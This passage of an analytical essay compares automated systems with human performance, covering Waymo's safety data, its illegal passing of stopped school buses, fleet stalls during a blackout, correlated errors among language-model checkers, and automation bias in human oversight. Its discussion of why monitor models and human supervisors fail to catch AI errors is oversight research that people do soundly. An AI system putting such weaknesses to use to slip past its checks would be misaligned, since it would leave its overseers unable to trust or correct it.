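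Under two of the principles, an automated vehicle could be safer than human drivers on average and still fall short. The first is that automated vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, such as cyclists. The second is that when a manufacturer compares its cars with human drivers, the data should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so being safer than the average American driver would not be enough.

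Most objections are that the standard is too low. In its response to an earlier call for evidence, RoSPA wrote that careful human driving should be "a floor, not a ceiling", because even careful drivers have lapses and machines have better sensors and constant attention. Some industry respondents replied that a higher standard would be neither realistic nor measurable, and one feared that overcautious cars would provoke aggressive driving by others. RoSPA seems right about what the technology could achieve, but "better than careful" gives manufacturers no definite target. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The consultation on the new draft closed on 9 September 2026.

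### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, a week after Britain published its draft, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving, in two parallel texts. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that UN Regulation 185 is binding under a 1958 agreement whose members include Japan and the European Union. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether to write it into their own law.

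Both texts require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must show this across the whole operating domain in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. It must also have an audited safety management system. Once the cars are in use, it must report collisions and other critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. The framework assumes that a car's software won't change its own driving behaviour by learning on the road, and it requires that someone be able to shut the system down remotely.

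The rules set no crash rate. A co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports collected with the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum. Two national authorities could therefore read the same evidence and disagree about whether a car matches a careful driver.

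An older UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, is more exact. It includes a mathematical model of a competent and careful driver. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, mention this model as a way to compare behaviour when crash data are scarce. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 100 km/h, the car travels 32 metres in that time. The automated car must avoid the collision if the model driver could have avoided it. This works because a cut-in can be described in terms of distances, speeds and braking. It would be much harder to model how a careful driver responds to a police officer's hand signals.

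Sources give different dates for when the new rules take effect, possibly because they describe different texts. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives roughly one month from adoption, while the British consultation gives an expected date of early 2027. The later date fits Regulation 185, because members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object to a new regulation. The earlier one may refer to the technical regulation, which Sandhu and colleagues expected to take effect about a month after formal notification.

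### How one fleet compares with human drivers

The largest comparison of automated and human driving comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
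|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The 95% figure depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count of 3 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is exact, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The figure for all injuries comes from about 180 crashes, which narrows the range to between 79% and 85%.

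Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the US rate of about one death per 100 million miles, average human drivers covering the same distance would be involved in roughly three deaths, and would have about a 7% chance of being involved in none. Even if Waymo had no deaths, that would be fairly weak evidence that it is safer than they are.

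The benchmark is the average human driver in the same areas, excluding freeways and weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards because an estimated 32% of such crashes never reach police records. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Newer vehicles don't explain the reduction either. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

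Waymo wrote the comparison itself, which is a reason for caution. But it must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, it publishes the underlying data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

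The percentage by which a company's cars reduce crashes depends on the local human drivers as well as on the cars, so a company could improve its percentage just by moving to a city with worse drivers. Waymo's cars have 0.81 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.56 in Phoenix, but the reduction relative to human drivers is larger in Atlanta (87% against 71%) because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high.

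The British and UN standards both refer to a careful driver, so none of this tests them directly. Waymo models such a driver as unimpaired and watching the danger, but says it can't calculate a comparable crash rate without knowing how many miles these people drive. To match Waymo's injury rate, a careful driver would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver. In the invented example, careful drivers crash a little more than half as often as the average driver. Waymo's cars are therefore probably safer than careful drivers on ordinary city streets, though by less than 82%.

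Crash rates also leave out some of the harm that automated cars can do. Thieme and colleagues describe an evening in June 2022 when more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours. Nobody was hurt, but an ambulance might have needed the road. The experts at their workshop warned that an automated system could have fewer everyday accidents than people do and still have more potential for catastrophe.

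### Passing stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In August 2025, Waymo released software that sometimes broke this rule. Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a change in how the software predicted the movements of other road users, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on.

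Waymo identified the problem in October and had new software in all the affected vehicles by 17 November. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. But Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 23 illegal passes by January 2026 and said they had continued after the recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one case a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

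On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the software fix had worked. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the new software. The query does not establish that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

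NHTSA's statement that the majority of incidents came after the fix shows that the problem continued, but not that the fix was useless. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query, including perhaps nine months of school. If the fix had prevented three quarters of the incidents each month, slightly more than half of the total could still have come after it, even without counting the growth of the fleet.

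One incident after the fix had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, says that five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

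The car did nothing unusual by the standard of the traffic around it, and Waymo could have used that as a defence. Its safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but Waymo still went ahead with the December software recall.

### Does a good average excuse a specific failure?

Someone who cares only about total harm could argue that the crashes Waymo's cars avoid outweigh their failure to stop for school buses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cars passed 100 school buses illegally and that one such pass in a thousand seriously injures a child. The expected harm is 0.1 serious injuries, far less than the harm from the 55 serious crashes avoided. On those numbers, a city would be much safer with Waymo's cars, even with the defect.

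That is a good argument for keeping the cars on the road, but it gives little reason to leave the defect unfixed. Passing school buses doesn't help the cars avoid crashes, so Waymo can remove the defect without losing the safety benefit. The relevant comparison for a repair decision is between the car with the defect and the same car without it. The comparison with human drivers matters only when a human would otherwise be driving.

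The average crash rate also can't reveal this kind of defect. The illegal passes added nothing to Waymo's crash rate because no car had hit a child at a bus stop. Bus cameras and school officials found the pattern, which involved a known hazard. Testing against a separate rule on passing stopped buses, with its own allowed failure rate, would have caught it if the tests had included the right situation. The British draft takes this approach by listing obeying traffic law as a separate principle.

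The failure also puts the risk on children, who may never ride in a robotaxi. A parent could reasonably object to a new danger at the bus stop even if adults in other cars are safer. The British rule against disproportionate risk to any group would support that objection, but a regulator would still have to decide how much extra risk is disproportionate.

When a repair isn't ready, a company can often restrict the operating domain. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were arriving at or leaving school. In a different recall, over cars that could drive into standing water on faster roads, NHTSA recorded that Waymo first responded by tightening its weather limits. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo kept its cars off freeways in November 2026 after 11 entries into closed lanes.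 These restrictions remove a small part of the service and keep most of the safety benefit.

If the only remedy were to withdraw the whole fleet, its average safety would matter much more, because passengers would go back to human drivers, who crash more often and also pass stopped school buses.

Even for a single accident, the comparison with a human driver depends on when it starts. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is a fair test of reaction time, but it starts with the car already travelling at 17 mph. A careful driver outside a school at drop-off time might have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

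### The case for not waiting

The best-known argument for a lenient standard is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves for the research organisation RAND. They compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands. Waymo cites this research to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

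A much simpler model shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, automated cars take over another 5% of all miles each year after their release, and the technology is 90% safer than the average driver by year 6. The table gives the lives saved over ten years and two ways early release could go wrong.

| Policy and outcome | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Total |
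|---|---|---|---|
| Release at 10% safer, improve to 90% in year 6 | 3,000 | 72,000 | 75,000 |
| Wait, then release at 90% safer in year 6 | 0 | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Release at 10% safer, never improve | 3,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| Release at 10% safer, public backlash ends the programme after year 5 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

Early release saves 48,000 more lives in the first comparison, but only 3,000 of those come from the years when the cars are slightly better than people. The other 45,000 come from having more automated cars on the road by the time the technology is good. The argument for early release therefore depends on the cars continuing to improve and the public continuing to accept them. If either assumption fails, waiting saves more lives, at least over these ten years.

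It also assumes that someone can measure a 10% advantage. If the cars were really 10% worse than the average driver, they would cause 3,000 extra deaths in the first five years instead of preventing that many. The result also depends on who switches. In the invented example with drunk and distracted drivers, a car that is 10% safer than average is much more dangerous than a careful driver, so deaths would rise if only careful people bought one.

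The argument applies poorly to the pump agent. A hospital can let the agent recommend rates for months while nurses make the decisions, and developers can use records of those recommendations to improve it without exposing patients to its mistakes. A car company can do something similar, but it has to pay a safety driver to sit in each car, which makes a large fleet expensive. The case for releasing an agent that is barely better than a person is weaker if the agent can improve with little independent use.

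### How much safer do people want machines to be?

Surveys suggest that many people want automated systems to be safer than human operators. In a 2019 survey of 499 people, Peng Liu and colleagues found that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is between five and six times lower than its human benchmark, so on that measure it would meet the first standard but fall far short of the second.

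In a 2021 paper, Azim Shariff and colleagues attributed part of this demand to people's belief that they drive better than average. To someone who believes that, a car that is safer than the average driver sounds less safe than their own driving. The belief can be true of most drivers, because a few very dangerous ones can raise the average crash rate well above everyone else's. In the invented example, drivers with about half the average crash rate cover 90% of the miles. People may still overestimate themselves, but many are right that a car that is only "better than average" would make them little safer.

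British research fits this explanation. The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three places and found moderate support for the careful and competent standard. Participants accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than an average driver's, although many found the phrase ambiguous. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that setting the standard above careful and competent could increase public support significantly, even though safety wasn't a priority for many respondents.

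A regulator can't determine from these answers which standard would save the most lives, but they are relevant to the assumption that the public will accept early, imperfect cars. If people expect a car to be five times as safe as a human driver, releasing one that is 10% safer could provoke the backlash that makes early release the worst policy in the table.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

The problem also arises in medicine. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system handled that class by itself.

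A review of 250 cases would catch a system that often makes serious mistakes. But if the doctors found no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (about one renewal in 84) at 95% confidence. Whether that matches a doctor's rate depends on how often doctors make serious mistakes with routine renewals, and on which doctor the patient would otherwise see. For some patients, the realistic alternative is a gap in treatment while they wait for an appointment.

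Doctronic had earlier compared its system with human clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases and reported that the treatment plans matched in all but four (99.2%). Agreement is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of safety, because a case counts as a match if the clinician and the system both overlook a dangerous drug interaction, and as a mismatch if only the system notices it.

The hospital could make the same mistake with the pump agent. If it scores the agent by how often the agent picks the rate a nurse would have picked, the agent can never score better than a nurse, and it has to copy nurses' mistakes to score that well. Measuring how long each patient's blood pressure stays in a safe range would give the agent credit for doing better than a nurse. It would also let the hospital check whether the agent does worse for a particular group of patients, which an overall agreement rate could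 hide.

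## Do machine errors call for a stricter standard than human errors?

Suppose the hospital scores the pump agent by what happens to patients, and finds that the agent and the nurses each set a dangerous rate once in 100,000 hours of infusion. The agent meets the human-equivalence standard. Someone could still hold it to a stricter standard than a nurse for four reasons: copies of a program share its flaws, the agent's mistakes are harder to anticipate, anyone who finds a weakness can exploit it in every copy, and blame is harder to assign.

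### The same average, all at once

At that frequency, a thousand pumps running continuously would be set to a dangerous rate about 88 times a year. Nurses would mostly make these mistakes one at a time, on different days and wards. Copies of an agent might too, but they could also produce the same yearly average by running for eleven years without a mistake and then all setting a dangerous rate on one afternoon.

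The harm would be much worse, because a nurse can correct one patient's wrong rate and a doctor can treat the effects, but there aren't enough nurses or doctors to do that for every patient at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components or copies fail at once for one shared reason. People have these failures too, since a badly printed label can mislead a whole ward, but nurses differ enough in training and habits that some will probably notice.

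San Francisco had a common-cause failure on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that the requests piled up, and some cars stood in the road waiting for a response.

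According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

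SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo has hundreds of cars in the city.

Many cars in a fleet can get stuck at once even when each one behaves sensibly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 800 cars share 20 remote assistants, and each assistant answers two requests a minute, or 40 a minute in total. On a normal day, each car asks for help once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute, and waits are short. In a blackout, each car needs an answer for every ten minutes of driving. Forty answers a minute can keep only 400 cars moving, so the other 400 are stopped at any moment, and each stop lasts about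 ten minutes.

Tests on one car would not have revealed this, because a single car that asks for help gets it. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets might have required freeing particular cars first. That is hard if the company treats each car as independent.

The pump agent has a similar weakness. Holding the last approved rate and calling a nurse works well for one pump, but if a network fault makes all twenty pumps on a unit do this at once, most of the patients will wait. The hospital could set a separate limit on how many pumps may need nurses to take over at once because of a single cause, based on how many patients the nurses on duty can manage manually. The licensing of individual nurses has no real equivalent to this limit, which is the best-supported way in which the standard should be stricter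 for machines.

### How often different models make the same mistake

The hospital could try to avoid shared flaws by having a model from a different company check the agent's decisions. The check is useful only if the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. More accurate models may therefore make fewer errors but be worse at catching each other's errors.

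Adding more models helps less than one might expect. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven makers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for each whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. If $k$ models have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

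$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

A correlation of 0 means the models fail independently, and 1 means they always fail together. The average here was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models of the same accuracy.

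Some of this could be because hard questions are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by grouping the questions by how much people disagreed about them. On the main test, difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or about 13% with finer groups. People share errors too, but apparently less, since panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This estimate is rough because Kohli drew from the pooled answers as if the people were interchangeable.

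Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the questions that every model got wrong. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Newer models may well solve those 17, but in mid-2026 no combination of these models would have included one that did. On multiple-choice science questions, the rate of such shared failures was close to zero. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of those questions, every model failed the same ten. A pump agent chooses from a continuous range of rates, so the open-ended results are probably more relevant.

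### What a second safeguard is worth

If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 ($0.01 \times 0.01$). The two-pilot calculation multiplied probabilities this way because two pilots rarely collapse on the same flight for the same reason.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause. Chen gives a formula for this situation. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the shared cause disables every safeguard, and $\alpha_0$ the chance that a safeguard otherwise fails on its own. With $m$ safeguards, the chance that all of them fail is

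$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^{\,m}$$

Here $\pi$ is 0.001 and $\alpha_0$ is about 0.009, so

$$\beta(2) \approx 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$$

The joint failure rate is about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times the rate for independent safeguards. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. A third safeguard exposed to the same cause would lower the rate to about 1.0 in 1,000, and adding more would not lower it further. Lowering it further would require removing the shared cause or adding a safeguard that it doesn't affect.

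When engineers know the correlation but not its cause, they can use a formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. For two safeguards with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both fail is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The table applies it to an agent that fails once in 100, checked by something that also fails once in 100.

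| What checks the agent | Correlation | Both fail, per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A fully independent safeguard | 0 | 0.1 |
| A safeguard that shares a tenth of the agent's failures | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| A language model from another maker (average in Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.0 |
| A second answer from the same model (measured by Chen) | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| An exact copy that always gives the same answer | 1 | 10 |

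The correlations in the third and fourth rows come from tests on which models failed much more often than once in 100, so those two results are rough. Even so, a hospital that multiplied 0.01 by 0.01 to estimate the chance that two language models both fail could underestimate it by a factor of about 40.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families reduces shared mistakes. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation between their mistakes fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The models were wrong so often that they would have accepted many of the same false claims by chance. For safeguards that fail once in 100 times, hardly any joint failures happen by chance, and the same drop in correlation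 would prevent about 27% of them. Diversity may therefore matter more for a pump than it did in this test.

A safeguard that works in a completely different way from the agent, such as the few lines of code that cap the dose, is likely to be better than another model. But it also has to use different information. If the agent and the dose cap both take the patient's weight from a record in the wrong units, both will fail, however different their software is.

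### Mistakes that are harder to anticipate

Hospitals arrange much of their work around the mistakes people are known to make. Surgical staff write on the limb they are about to operate on and count the instruments afterwards. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that language models need different precautions. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, or when they are tired or distracted, and they often know they are unsure. A language model's mistakes seem to come at random and with full confidence. The model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong.

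Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of nurses' dangerous mistakes happen in 10% of infusion hours, such as the end of a night shift. If a colleague double-checks the rate during those hours and catches every mistake, 20% remain. If the agent makes as many mistakes but they are spread evenly across all infusion hours, the same check leaves 90%. The agent then causes 4.5 times as many dangerous infusion rates as the nurses, even though both make the same number of mistakes.

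This is a good reason to hold the agent to a stricter standard until testing shows where it makes mistakes. The reason gets weaker as testing improves, because the hospital can add checks wherever the agent is weak. Schneier and Sanders also wrote an essay rather than reporting an experiment, and they list several ways models fail like people, such as giving different answers when someone rewords a question.

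Their description of the errors as seemingly random is compatible with the measurements of shared errors. A mistake can look random to a nurse even if most models would make it. The nurse then wouldn't know where to look for it, and a second model would probably miss it.

### Exploits and blame

A con artist who fools one nurse has to start again with the next, who may have heard about it, but a trick that works on one copy of an agent should work on every copy until someone changes the software. Attackers therefore have reason to spend far more effort looking for such a trick. An attack that takes $100,000 to develop costs $100,000 per target if it is used on one copy, but only $10 per target if it is used on ten thousand. Using agents with different designs doesn't always prevent this, since the ring attacks on the Go program KataGo also worked on a version with a different neural network.

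Estimates of how likely an attack is should therefore account for the number of copies in use. A hospital that tests a single pump and asks whether anyone would bother to attack it will underestimate the risk to the same model in ten thousand wards.

Difficulty assigning blame is a weaker reason for a stricter standard. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that an identified, licensed clinician is responsible for an unaided decision, whereas responsibility for an algorithm's output is spread among its developers, the organisations that deploy it and its users. That can leave an injured patient with nobody to hold responsible. A stricter standard would reduce the number of failures but would not settle who is responsible for those that remain, which a rule naming the responsible party would do.

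Accountability can also affect how many mistakes people make. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors with automated aids, while following procedure alone gave less protection. If nurses assume the manufacturer is responsible for the rate, they may check it less carefully.

### Can a nurse catch the agent's mistakes?

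Many proposals for safe AI rely on a human supervisor. If a nurse supervises an agent and has different weaknesses from it, the nurse should be able to catch mistakes that a second model would miss. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking independently, makes this harder.

Researchers at Ohio State University tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses (*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Each participant reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They had no AI help, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations of the relevant data, or both. Good performance meant high concern for patients with an emergency and low concern for the others.

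*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A 100% drop would mean that participants no longer distinguished emergencies from other cases, and a larger drop would mean that they worried more about non-emergency patients than about emergency patients.

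The AI did poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily alone. Participants who saw a misleading prediction got those cases wrong too, although that is where a supervisor should be most useful. The annotations made little difference, even though they showed data that didn't support the wrong prediction.

Most participants were students working through past cases, so experienced nurses at a bedside might do better. The figures also cover only the best and worst predictions. At the midpoint of each range, the AI would raise average performance if fewer than about 36% of its predictions were of the most misleading kind. An AI tool can therefore help on average while making its users much worse at catching its mistakes.

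Other studies support this conclusion. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, novice readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experts classified 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. If the same percentages applied to the pump agent, and it set a wrong rate once in 100 decisions, an expert would miss about 5.5 of the 10 wrong rates in 1,000 decisions. A novice would miss about 8, adding about as much protection as asking the same model again.

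The effect was smaller in a study Stein cites, in which clinicians across 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the AI explained its biased advice, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline. Adding a second person may not help either, because in another experiment teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag.

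Sources disagree about whether experience protects people from AI's mistakes. Stein concludes that experts are less vulnerable but not immune, which fits the mammogram results. The Ohio State researchers say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Long use may also weaken the skills a supervisor needs. Sánchez reports that doctors who had routinely used AI in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before they started using it. Other changes over the same period could explain some of that drop.

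Not every study finds that AI sways doctors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between doctors' notes from consultations that a chatbot had prepared and notes from those it hadn't. This is reassuring about AI's everyday influence on doctors, but the trial didn't isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong, so it can't show how many mistakes the doctors would have caught.

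A hospital could make nurses' checks more independent by asking them to write down their own rate before they see the agent's. Stein recommends structured independent verification of this kind for nuclear safety reviews. It takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so a hospital might do it only for the most dangerous drugs. If nurses simply approve the agent's rates, the hospital shouldn't count them as a separate safeguard when it decides how often the agent may fail.

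### Advantages of shared software

When copies of a system share a flaw, the same update can fix all of them, faster than any hospital could retrain all its nurses. After the power cut, for example, Waymo began updating its whole fleet to give the cars more information about outages.

Software flaws are also discovered sooner. Suppose that all the pump agent's dangerous rates have a single cause that occurs at random once in 100,000 hours. A thousand pumps would encounter it after about four days, whereas a nurse who worked 2,000 hours a year would take 50 years. If the manufacturer needs 30 days to fix the software, the pumps will set about eight dangerous rates in total and then no more from that cause. Nurses with the same error rate would continue to make 88 such mistakes a year.

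That works because the cause turns up in different pumps at different times. If it reaches every pump at once, as the power cut reached the robotaxis, all the failures happen before anyone can write a fix. So at the same error rate, a lenient standard can be enough for flaws that appear one pump at a time, while flaws that a single event could trigger everywhere can require a strict one.

The repair may also fail or cause new problems. The Ohio State researchers argue that patching alone can't make a system safe, because testing always misses some weaknesses and patches can add more. Waymo's school-bus recall was for a fault introduced by a software release. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by updating ten pumps and watching them before updating the other 990.

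Another advantage of software is that, unlike nurses, it doesn't become less vigilant with fatigue, interruptions or heavy caseloads. But it can make the same error consistently, and Sánchez warns that an algorithm's accuracy can drift unnoticed when the patient population changes.

The best evidence that people and imperfect machines can work well together comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by the standard method, in which two people read each scan, or with AI support. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and took 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. This was a large randomised trial with real patients, while most of the evidence on automation bias comes from simulations or small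 studies. It shows that automation bias didn't cancel out the benefit of AI support, though it doesn't show that the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

### A checker that misses three hazards in ten

An agent that is too unreliable to work alone may still be a useful checker. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues this for laboratory safety. LabSafety Bench tested how well AI models identify laboratory hazards, and its developers concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy because none passed 70% accuracy. Radpour replies that this conclusion treats the AI as the only safeguard. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots a partly different 70%, together they will miss fewer than the researcher would alone.

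If the researcher and the AI miss hazards independently, the fraction both miss is $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$, so together they find 94%. If their misses had the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured between models, they would find about 87%. If the AI misses everything the researcher misses, they find 80%, the same as the researcher alone.

Those figures assume that the researcher searches just as carefully with the AI as without it. Suppose the researcher accepts all the AI's correct warnings, but finds only a share $h$ of the hazards that the AI misses. Together they find

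$$0.7 + 0.3\,h$$

This is more than the researcher's 80% only if $h$ is above one third. With the mammogram figures, an expert ($h = 0.455$) and the AI would find about 84% of hazards, but a novice ($h = 0.198$) and the AI would find 76%, less than the researcher alone. Mammograms are not laboratory hazards, and Radpour offers an argument rather than an experiment, so these results only show how much depends on the person. Radpour acknowledges that the benefit disappears when people defer to the AI uncritically, but expects this to be less of a problem when the AI only gives advice or audits their work. However, the Ohio State AI also only gave advice, and participants still made mistakes by following it.

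Radpour also treats false alarms as a minor nuisance compared with a missed hazard. That is reasonable for a single alarm but not for dozens a day, such as the pump agent's false handovers to nurses.

For the pump, the argument suggests swapping the roles. The nurse sets the rate first, and the agent then warns if the rate looks dangerous. This reduces automation bias because the nurse decides before seeing the agent's opinion. An agent that got 30% of rates wrong would be far too dangerous to set them itself, but one that caught 70% of nurses' dangerous rates would prevent a great deal of harm, as long as the nurses didn't become less careful.

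## How robust are current AI agents?

A hospital can tolerate more mistakes from an agent that only checks the rates a nurse sets than from one that sets them itself, so it needs to know how well real agents perform before choosing a role for one. The most detailed measurements are of language-model agents doing office work. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks).

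The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning through several steps. People typically get more than 90% of them right. In the second, τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a simulated database. The Princeton team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

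The team scored each model on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which it groups together as "reliability".

### The same task several times

The simplest test is to give an agent an identical task again. The protocol calls for five runs of each task. If $q$ is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is

$$(2q - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if exactly half of the runs succeed. Outcome consistency is the average score over all the tasks. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks five times each, and succeeds 5, 4, 3 and 0 times. The shares are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so the agent's outcome consistency is

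$$\frac{1^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + (-1)^2}{4} = \frac{1 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 1}{4} = 0.60$$

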